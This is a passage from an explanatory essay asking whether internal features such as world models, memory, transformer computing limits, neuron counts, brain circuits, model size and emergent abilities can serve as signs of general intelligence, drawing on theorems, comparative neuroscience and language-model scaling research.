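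Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001 has a bound of 0.071, slightly better than that of the more reliable agent at depth 101. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an accident has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at depth 1,001 with δ = 0.2 is about 0.0016, so the agent could treat the accident as impossible.

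Richens and colleagues prove that agents whose goals concern only the next state don't need a world model. If one button opens the door 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, such an agent only has to know which button is better. It would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%, so we can't use its choices to put bounds on either probability. But when an agent has to complete a long sequence of sub-goals, the best plan can depend on how much more likely one result is than another.

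Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. With goals of depth up to 600, the average error was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced. These agents already had explicit world models, which they used for planning, although the procedure had no access to them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure works, but not that agents without an explicit model acquire one anyway. The evidence for that is the theorem and studies that have found world models inside trained networks.

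The theorem partly answers Brooks, who thought that intelligent machines could do without internal representations of the world. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information needed to simulate the environment, but not that this information is stored in one place or that the agent uses it to plan. A robot built from Brooks's layers of simple reactions would satisfy the theorem if the layers together made the right choices. Brooks could therefore be right that an agent needs no central model, but not that it can pursue long and varied goals without containing information about how its world works.

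An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to pursue many goals in a fixed one. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose a warning light and an alarm in a cockpit always come on at the same instant. A pilot who only flies that aircraft doesn't need to know whether the light triggers the alarm or the alarm triggers the light, unless a mechanic might disconnect the light. The theorem supports Bakshi's claim that general intelligence requires causal reasoning.

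### Randomness, hidden states and memory

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can see everything relevant. Neither assumption is true of most real agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both.

An agent that chooses at random reveals less about what it knows. In the door example, a robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the button. Cifuentes therefore has to assume a failure rate below one half. The bounds are also looser. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, they are about 0.64 at depth 11, 0.13 at depth 101 and 0.035 at depth 1,001. The bound at depth 11 is useless because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5.

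More surprisingly, the theorem still holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all the states look the same. This is because the goals in the proof have no deadline. The agent can wander at random until it happens to press the button in front of the door often enough, so the only decision that matters is the bet it makes at the start. It might win the bet without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that adding a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Expressing the goals in terms of what the agent observes would also make it false, because an agent to which everything looks the same could then be perfect without knowing anything about its world. The extension is mathematically correct, but it depends heavily on the kind of goal that Richens and colleagues chose.

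Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The robot can choose between an unbroken run of openings and an unbroken run of failures, instead of betting on how many times out of ten the door will open. Suppose a perfect robot would rather bet on three openings in a row than on a single failure, but would rather bet on a single failure than on four openings in a row. Then P³ is at least 1 − P and P⁴ is at most 1 − P, which is only possible if P is between about 0.68 and 0.72. Two choices are therefore enough to estimate the button's reliability to within a few percentage points.

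Another unrealistic assumption is that the agent does fairly well at every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good performance on average. Nayebi calls its results selection theorems because they show which internal structures good performance selects for. They also rely on bets. If one bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that picks the worse bet with probability w wins 0.75 − 0.5w of the time. Relative to the best possible win rate of 0.75, this is a shortfall of 2w/3. An agent with an average shortfall of 2% therefore picks the worse bet only 3% of the time, so something inside it must distinguish the two bets.

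The argument for memory is similar. Suppose an agent can reach the same spot by two routes, and the bet that wins 75% of the time after one route wins only 25% of the time after the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average shortfall is a third however it bets. An agent with a much smaller average shortfall must therefore remember something about how it got there.

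Nayebi derives modularity by dividing the tests into separate blocks, such as navigation and conversation. An agent with a low enough average shortfall must keep in memory the distinctions that matter within each block. This is a weak kind of modularity, because the agent doesn't need separate parts to hold the information for each block and could store it all in one thoroughly tangled memory. The result therefore gives little support to Yudkowsky's picture of the mind as a set of specialised organs.

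Two further results in the same paper limit what anyone can learn from an agent's bets. When the agent can't see everything, its choice between betting on rain and betting against it shows only whether rain is more likely than not. To find the probability, an observer has to offer the agent a series of choices between betting on rain and lotteries with known odds. The second result is that some causal questions can't be answered even with a perfect record of what each action tends to do. If two drugs each cure half of all patients, for example, the cure rates don't show whether the patients cured by one drug would also have recovered on the other.

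Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that must work in several environments without being told which one it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions at the same spot, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them when it gets there. The closer the agent is to optimal, the more completely its memory must separate them. A second theorem shows that one can read the local transition probabilities out of memory, provided that the memory can already predict how the agent would do at a set of one-step test goals. This condition assumes much of the conclusion, since predicting such results is nearly the same as knowing what each action does.

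To illustrate the theorems, Yamin and colleagues built ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows which arm to take, but in one version of the world the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent has to discover this by trying them.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers its recent states and actions | 88% |
| Recurrent network, sees states only | 75% |
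| Recurrent network, sees states and its own actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told which version it is in | 100% |

Picking an arm at random would have succeeded half the time. The agent without memory did worse because its training pushed it in opposite directions at the fork, so it often failed to choose an arm before time ran out. Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the version of the world from each agent's internal activity. When the agents first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, as expected, because they had not yet tested the controls. After they had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory, but still at chance for the agent without.

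### Why a world model doesn't reveal general intelligence

Together, the theorems give good reason to think that an agent needs a world model to pursue long and varied goals, and needs memory when the right action depends on something it can no longer see. But finding either one in a system does not show that the system is generally intelligent.

One problem is that the detection would be circular. The error bound applies to agents with a known failure rate on goals of a known depth, and the procedure extracts the model by giving the agent goals of that kind. Anyone who knows the failure rate has already measured the ability that the model was supposed to reveal. Someone who doesn't know it can still run the procedure and get a table of probabilities, but they would have to check the table against the real environment, which amounts to another test of the agent's performance.

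World models are also common in narrow systems. Deep Blue contained the rules of chess, which predict exactly how any move will change the board. Richens and colleagues call an agent general if it can pursue many goals in a single environment, and the environment in their experiment had only 20 states. Memory is no better as a sign, since the successful agents in ForkWorld had it and could only walk along a corridor. Both features may be necessary for general intelligence, as a supply of energy is, and still be nearly useless as signs of it.

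The problem is worse because researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that they apply it to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a model. If every policy counts, every agent has a world model, which is the same problem as with the open drain.

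The structure that an agent must have also depends on its tasks. "Necessity is task-relative", as Nayebi puts it, and no theorem can show that an agent must track a distinction that none of its tasks depend on. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember nothing that the tests don't require, their memories must contain the same information, though they may label it differently. To derive the structure of a generally intelligent system in this way, one would first have to specify which tasks it must be able to do, and definitions of AGI disagree about those tasks.

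The theorems are more useful for ruling systems out. An inspector who finds that a controller keeps no memory from one moment to the next can conclude, without testing it, that it will not reliably solve ForkWorld. Richens and colleagues conclude more broadly that training an agent to be competent at long goals in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent will have to learn as it goes.

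How many different environments a system can model, or how quickly it can learn to model a new one, might be a better indicator than whether it has a world model. But these are abilities, so measuring them would be a behavioural test. The second is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

### What transformers can compute

Other proofs show which problems a machine could possibly solve, given its design. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. It can do many operations in parallel within each layer, but only a limited number one after another. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size whose components can check whether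 enough of their inputs are on.

Working out the final order of five differently coloured cups from a list of instructions for rearranging them appears to be outside this class. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that contains it. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem for lists of every length.

The limit disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate steps. It can write the order of the cups after the first instruction, read that back, write the order after the second, and so on, so that it performs more operations in sequence the more it writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps a slightly modified transformer:

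- If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve the cup problem and every other problem that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible situations.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.

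The fixed number of layers is a reasonable argument that a transformer can't be generally intelligent if it has to answer immediately, but current models write long chains of reasoning first. As with memory and the harness, the conclusion depends on what counts as part of the system.

The proofs rule out a single method that works for inputs of every length, but a deep enough transformer can still track the cups for any list up to a given length without writing anything down. A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

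Some people see Turing completeness as a more ambitious sign of generality. A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete if they have unlimited precision and can take unlimited steps. If intelligence is a kind of computation, a Turing-complete system with the right program could in principle be intelligent.

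But many systems that nobody would call intelligent are also Turing-complete. Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, is one example, and the card game Magic: The Gathering is another. Apart from its finite memory, so is any ordinary computer, including one used only to play chess. Suppose that, of the 1,000 systems considered earlier, all 100 general ones and 855 of the 900 narrow ones ran on Turing-complete machinery. Finding this feature in a system would then raise the probability that it was general from 10% to about 10.5%.

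## Evidence from brains, across species and among people

Theorems can show what a general system must contain, but finding out which features are common among general systems and rare among narrow ones takes observation. Brains are the obvious things to observe. Scientists have compared the brains of species that seem to differ in intelligence, and of people whose test scores differ.

### Brain size

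The human brain weighs about 1.5 kg. An elephant's weighs about three times as much, and some whales' weigh up to six times as much. Cows and chimpanzees both have brains of about 400 g, though their abilities differ strikingly, as the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel points out in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013).

The usual correction for body size is the encephalization quotient, an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. The reasoning is that a larger body needs more brain to run it, and only the surplus is available for thinking. Humans have a quotient of 7 to 8, whales and dolphins about 3, and the African elephant 1.3, close to that of a camel or a squirrel. But the quotient misranks even some primates, since capuchin monkeys have a higher one than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and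 colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, write that researchers favoured the quotient because it singles out humans. If so, humans' top ranking is little evidence that the quotient measures intelligence.

### Counting neurons

Brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons (nerve cells). In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quick way to count them. They dissolve a brain region into a liquid in which only the cell nuclei remain intact, stir it until the nuclei are evenly spread, stain the nuclei that came from neurons and count those in a few small samples. Small samples of solid tissue would be misleading because the density of neurons varies from place to place.

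Neuron counts for more than 30 species showed that brain weight rises faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger. A primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent brain of human size would have about 12 billion neurons, while the human brain has 86 billion. These results made the total number of neurons look like a promising marker of general intelligence, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues later found that most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement.

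| | Human | African elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1.5 kg | 4.6 kg |
| All neurons | 86 billion | 257 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 69 billion | 251 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 5.6 billion |

Herculano-Houzel had proposed that cognitive ability rises with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, but the elephant far exceeds humans on that measure. After the count, she and her colleagues concluded that the human advantage lies in the cortex alone, and suggested that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons process signals from its trunk and its very low-pitched calls. They may be right, but they narrowed the marker in response to the elephant, so the elephant can't also count as a successful test of it. They also counted neurons in only one elephant.

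Whales are a separate test of the marker, and it does badly on them. Herculano-Houzel predicted that a 3.65 kg whale brain would have about 21 billion neurons in total if whales followed the same rule as rodents. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues counted cells in thin slices of tissue and estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex, alone. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives averages for the human cortex of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion from three studies, all far below the whale estimate. If that estimate is right, either pilot whales are more intelligent than people or the number of cortical neurons is not enough to explain intelligence.

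Birds are difficult for the opposite reason, because some do well on cognitive tests with brains that weigh only a few grams. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) used the dissolving method and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. In parrots and corvids (the family of crows and ravens), an unusually large share of these neurons is in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. The larger-brained parrots and corvids have at least as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much bigger brains.

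This explains much of the cleverness of birds, but not all of it. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. According to *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, ravens succeed every time, as chimpanzees do, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times larger. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium and a chimpanzee probably has about 6 billion in its cortex, so equal numbers of neurons can't explain their equal performance. The task may simply be too easy to show a difference between them.

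Parrots and corvids have similar brain sizes and neuron densities, so Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, expected 38 parrots of four species to do about as well as corvids on the same task. The parrots succeeded on 45% of trials and the corvids on 96%. In some of the failed trials, the parrots touched the tube away from the food, perhaps out of curiosity. Ignoring those touches raises the parrots' score to 57%, and the great green macaws' from 59% to 77%, but the African grey parrots stay at about 35%. The gap means that either the number of neurons is a poor guide to self-control or the cylinder task doesn't measure it well.

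Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, raise a more general objection. In both birds and mammals, neuron numbers rise with body mass, so a high count may mean only that the animal is large. In addition, some small-brained fish have abilities comparable to those of primates. Caspar and colleagues were responding to Herculano-Houzel, who had estimated dinosaur neuron numbers from fossil skulls and suggested that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes.

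### Layers and circuits

Another proposed marker is the arrangement of neurons. The mammalian neocortex has six layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), anatomists in the early 20th century thought advanced cognition required this structure. A bird's pallium looks like clumps, so they assumed birds acted largely by reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found circuits in the clumps that resembled those of the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different regions, which suggested they had evolved separately.

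The dispute affects how much we can infer from the resemblance. If both groups inherited the circuit from an ancestor that lived 320 million years ago, they may simply have kept it. If they evolved it separately, it is more likely to be something a clever vertebrate needs, or at least one of the easier ways for a vertebrate to evolve intelligence.

For *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues injected chick embryos with a chemical that labels newly formed cells, then compared chicks with mice and geckos. Most of the chick measurements used five to nine animals at each of three stages of development. In all three species, sensory signals pass through one group of neurons that receives them, a second that combines them with other information and a third that sends the result to the rest of the brain. But the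 groups form in different regions of the embryo and in a different order. In the chick's main circuit, the receiving neurons form first, while in the mouse other cortical neurons form before them. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the similar circuits had evolved separately.

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024) identified cell types from the genes active in 91,829 cells from adult chickens. Nearly all the inhibitory neurons, which damp down activity in other neurons, had clear counterparts in mice. Excitatory neurons, which pass activity on, matched well in the hippocampal region but had diverged in much of the rest of the pallium. A third team, in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the DNA sequences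 that control each cell type's genes, and also found that the inhibitory cells matched. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have inherited some cell types from their common ancestor, but not the finished circuits. Specialists disagree about whether this vindicates Karten or Puelles.

Crows show that an animal can solve difficult problems without a six-layered neocortex. According to *Conscious birds*, birds have something like cortical layers only in the sensory areas of the pallium. These areas don't include the region that works most like our prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-restraint. The three-stage circuit is more likely to be a requirement for general intelligence, since clever birds and clever mammals both have it. But it is a poor indicator of general intelligence, because chickens and geckos have it too.

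### Why so few cases settle so little

Octopuses open jars, solve puzzles and escape from tanks. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have no pallium, and most of their roughly 500 million neurons are in their arms. If what they do counts as intelligence, intelligence doesn't require any of the anatomy that mammals and birds share except neurons, which jellyfish also have.

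Only a handful of intelligent lineages are as independent of one another as apes, crows and octopuses. If half of all lineages had some feature unrelated to intelligence, the probability that all three had it by chance would be one in eight, which is far too high to rule out coincidence. Studying another hundred species of crow would hardly help, because they inherited most of their features from the same ancestors. The markers also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that birds that invent new behaviour tend to have larger brains, larger brains relative to their bodies and more pallial neurons.

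Researchers also lack a good measure of general intelligence. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that no equivalent of an IQ test works across species, and that many of crows' best-known abilities could be specialised adaptations. A jay that remembers where it hid its food might have a good memory in general or a good memory only for hiding places. Without knowing which, we can't say whether the jay is a general or a narrow system, and we need to classify species this way to compare how often a feature occurs in each group and judge whether it indicates generality. If "general" means having anything like the human range of abilities, only one living species qualifies, and the comparison across species is again an argument from one example.

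### Brain volume and test scores among people

Comparing people avoids some of these problems because everyone can take the same tests and researchers can scan thousands of brains. They usually combine scores from several tests into an estimate of the general factor, *g*.

*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) was the largest review of brain volume and IQ at the time, covering 194 independent samples and more than 26,000 people. Earlier reviews had disagreed about the size of the correlation, so Pietschnig and colleagues analysed the data in many defensible ways to see how much the choice of method mattered. Most of the correlations were in the mid-0.20s, and the full range was 0.10 to 0.37.

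The best single sample comes from UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, estimated *g* from four tests and compared it with brain scans. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives the correlation with total brain volume as 0.276 in 18,426 people aged 44 to 81, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.252 to 0.300. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for:

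$$r^2 = 0.276^2 \approx 0.076$$

Brain volume therefore accounts for about 7.6% of the variation in *g* in this sample, and the rest comes from other causes and measurement error. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, knowing someone's brain volume would reduce the typical error of a guess from 15 points to 14.4. Of two people, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 59% of the time.

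An earlier analysis found a somewhat higher correlation of 0.39, or 15% of the variance, in the studies with the best intelligence tests. In *Beyond a bigger brain*, Stuart Ritchie and colleagues accounted for roughly a fifth of the variance in *g* among people aged about 73 by combining total brain volume with measures such as the thickness of the cortex and the condition of the brain's wiring. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must be able to compensate for size.

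### The parieto-frontal theory

Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies in 2007 and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory, which attributes differences in intelligence to a network of areas across the brain. According to the theory, areas at the back and sides of the brain process what a person sees and hears, and the parietal cortex, near the top and rear, turns this into a more abstract representation. The frontal cortex then works with the parietal cortex to test possible answers, and the anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, helps select one response and suppress the others. People differ in how well these areas work and how well the white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, connects them.

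The studies behind the theory agreed only loosely, and few of the areas appeared in even half of them. Scans also can't show whether a person needs an area to think well or merely uses it. Injuries provide better evidence. Jan Gläscher and colleagues mapped the injuries of 241 patients in 2010 and found that low *g* was associated with damage to particular frontal and parietal areas, mostly on the left, and to the fibres that link them. In the same year, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues studied fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in 80 patients. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active during difficult tasks of almost any kind, had lost more fluid intelligence. The amount of damage elsewhere made little difference.

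This network is perhaps the closest thing in the human brain to a structural sign of generality, because so many different tasks rely on it. An inspector could look for a component that a machine uses for every kind of difficult problem. But macaques also seem to have a version of the network, so finding such a component would not show that the machine had anything like the human range of abilities.

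Other researchers have tried to predict intelligence scores from connectivity, the degree to which activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. A model can always find patterns in the data used to build it, so it must be tested on people it has not seen. Julien Dubois and colleagues (2018) used scans of 884 people at rest. They repeatedly built a model from all but one family, then used it to predict that family's scores. The predictions correlated with the real scores at about 0.46, which corresponds to about 20% of the variance. Jonas Thiele and colleagues (2024) built models from 806 people and tested them on 322 others. Many different combinations of connections across the whole brain predicted intelligence, as did connections in the areas that the parieto-frontal theory emphasises. That makes it harder to identify any one set of connections as the source of differences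 in intelligence.

### Ranking people is not detecting intelligence

These studies rank people, all of whom have general intelligence. If Yudkowsky is right that complex machinery is nearly universal in a species, the studies will miss the most essential features because nearly everyone has them. For example, nearly everyone studied has a working thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Having one therefore explains none of the variation between them, although nobody could take an intelligence test without it.

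The features that do vary may not help with detection. Engine size helps predict which of two cars is faster, but it doesn't help distinguish cars from motorboats. Neuron counts have the same limitation. The studies in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found that some people have twice as many cortical neurons as others, with a lowest count of 7.2 billion. Gorillas have an estimated 33 billion neurons in total, including about 7 to 8 billion in the cortex if it contains the usual fifth to a quarter. The estimates come from different studies and may not be fully comparable, but they make it unlikely that any cortical neuron count separates all people from all other apes.

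A predictor built from scans of people also could not be used on a machine, because it depends on measurements that have no counterpart in a computer, such as the correlation between activity in two particular patches of cortex. Even if someone invented a counterpart, the predictor would only estimate where the machine would rank if it were a person.

### Reasoning without language

People who have general intelligence usually also have language, which raises the question of whether one depends on the other. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. The men could no longer reliably tell who did what to whom in sentences such as "the man chased the lion", which still make sense when the nouns are swapped. Yet they could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered and solve problems with brackets.

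This bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity. The men had largely lost the ability to tell "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John", but they had kept a very similar ability with numbers. So if the brain has a system for combining symbols, it may have more than one.

Woolgar and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in 2018, when they looked again at patients with brain injuries. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage to the language network did not. In healthy people, too, the language areas respond weakly or not at all to arithmetic and logic puzzles.

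These findings show that fluent language and reasoning are separable in an adult brain, so a structure that produces one isn't necessarily a sign of the other. They don't show that people could become generally intelligent without ever having had a language, because Varley's patients had learned arithmetic with the help of words long before their injuries. Language and reasoning also need not be separable in the same way in a machine, since a network that learns to reason from text might well use the same components for both.

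### A larger primate brain or a new component?

Humans can do mathematics and build telescopes, and chimpanzees can't. Scientists disagree about whether this is because we have more of what chimpanzees have or because we have something else.

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, called the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". It has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, distributed in the usual way. The cortex makes up about 82% of the human brain's mass, which looks exceptional, but it contains about the same share of the brain's neurons as in other mammals. Mariana Gabi and colleagues found that humans do not have a disproportionate number of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the region traditionally thought to set humans apart, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016).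 *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* adds that other primates have counterparts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the regions most closely associated with language.

On this view, other apes never developed such brains because they couldn't eat enough to support them. Herculano-Houzel estimates that every billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 86 billion in a human brain use about 516, a quarter of what a person needs. An ancestor with a brain like an orangutan's would have needed another 360 kilocalories a day to support as many neurons as a modern human has. Cooking may have made this possible, since cooked food provides more energy and takes less time to eat.

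The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others think that humans have a new ability to combine symbols into expressions in a kind of mental language. Their evidence includes an experiment published in 2021 by Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues. Participants saw six four-sided shapes, five of which were the same apart from their size and orientation, and had to pick the odd one out. French adults, French preschoolers and Himba adults from northern Namibia with little or no schooling all found this much easier when the five were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. Baboons learned to pick out the odd image, but the regularity of the shapes made no difference to them. A standard neural network for recognising images predicted the baboons' errors well. To predict the humans' errors, the researchers had to add a model that used exact properties such as right angles and parallel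 sides.

The experiment is good evidence that people and baboons perceive shapes differently. It is weaker evidence of a new component, because making a network large enough can also produce abilities that smaller versions lack, and because baboons are more distantly related to people than chimpanzees are. The neuron counts are inconclusive because they would not reveal a small change in wiring, just as weighing two computers would not reveal that they were running different programs. Both sides could be right about what they have measured. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, which broadly accepts the scaled-up account, points out that the parts of the brain did not all grow in proportion.

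Evidence from extinct humans would help if we knew more about how they thought. Herculano-Houzel estimates that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had between 76 and 90 billion neurons, which is within the modern range. If they could have learned calculus, that would fit the view that the number of neurons is what matters, but if not, something else must have changed.

If the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, engineers might reach AGI by enlarging an existing design, and there may be no distinctive structure for an inspector to find. Size would be the main sign, and some forecasters use estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AGI will arrive. But size is informative only within a suitable design. A brain built on the rodent plan quickly becomes enormous as neurons are added, and the elephant has three times as many neurons as we do, mostly in its cerebellum.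 Scaling worked for primates, but it may not work for any particular kind of artificial network.

If human brains have a new component, enlarging an AI design that lacks it will not be enough to produce general intelligence unless training happens to create the component. Inspectors could then look for it, and finding it might be good evidence of general intelligence if narrow systems rarely had it. But proponents of this view currently describe the component by what it allows people to do. Nobody has identified the circuit responsible, so nobody knows what its counterpart in a machine would look like.

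## Evidence from inside artificial networks

Artificial networks are much easier to inspect than brains. Researchers can record the activity of every unit, remove any component, and retrain the network from scratch with one thing changed. They can also compare networks that do thousands of tasks with networks that do only one.

### Architecture

A network's architecture is its design before training. Most language models, weak and strong, share the transformer architecture. GPT-2, a 2019 model that often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, was a transformer, and so are most of the models that have since far surpassed it. Some transformers can only add pairs of whole numbers. Learning that a system is a transformer therefore hardly changes the probability that it is general.

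Changing the architecture also makes less difference than one might expect. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and their loss measures how poorly they predict it. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 snapshots of models during training. Some were transformers, and others used Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back over all of it. Models with the same training data and the same loss did almost equally well on test questions, whichever design they used. Changing the training data made a much larger difference. The comparison covered only a few existing designs, so a new one might still behave differently.

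An earlier case shows that a model can lack an ability for reasons other than its architecture. GPT-3, from 2020, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that this might be because its architecture reads text in only one direction. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that PaLM, which has the same basic architecture and about three times as many parameters (adjustable numbers), later beat chance.

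### Size and training computation

Size separates weak language models from strong ones much better than architecture does. The usual way to describe its effect is a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss. The loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.2, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used law as

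$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

p is the number of parameters and d is the number of tokens in the training data. ε is the loss that would remain however large p and d became, and researchers estimate the other constants from smaller models. If ι were one third, halving the second term would take eight times as many parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to p × d, so developers can also use the law to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

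Loss has followed such curves over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale, but the pattern is easy to miss. Lourie and colleagues trained small models with different combinations of settings, such as how strongly each example changes the weights. They could not see a scaling law when they tried 4 combinations at each model size, and they needed 256 to estimate one accurately. A scaling law therefore predicts what well-tuned training can achieve.

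Size and computation are signs of generality only when the training data are broad. A developer could spend as much computation on a network that learns only chess. Even for language models, the scaling law doesn't specify the loss at which general intelligence begins. It can predict that the next model will be slightly better at guessing tokens, but not whether that model will be able to run a business or learn an unfamiliar game.

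### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then jumped well above chance. The LaMDA family of models made the same jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

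Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has L digits, the model gets each one right with probability q, and its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is

$$\text{Accuracy} = q^{L}$$

For a five-digit answer, steady improvement in q produces a sharp rise in accuracy:

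| Probability of getting each digit right | Perfect answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Multiple-choice scores can mislead in a similar way. If the probability a model assigns to the correct one of two answers rises from 49% to 51%, its score goes from zero to one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of these two scoring rules. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they asked more questions, even its smallest versions scored above chance.

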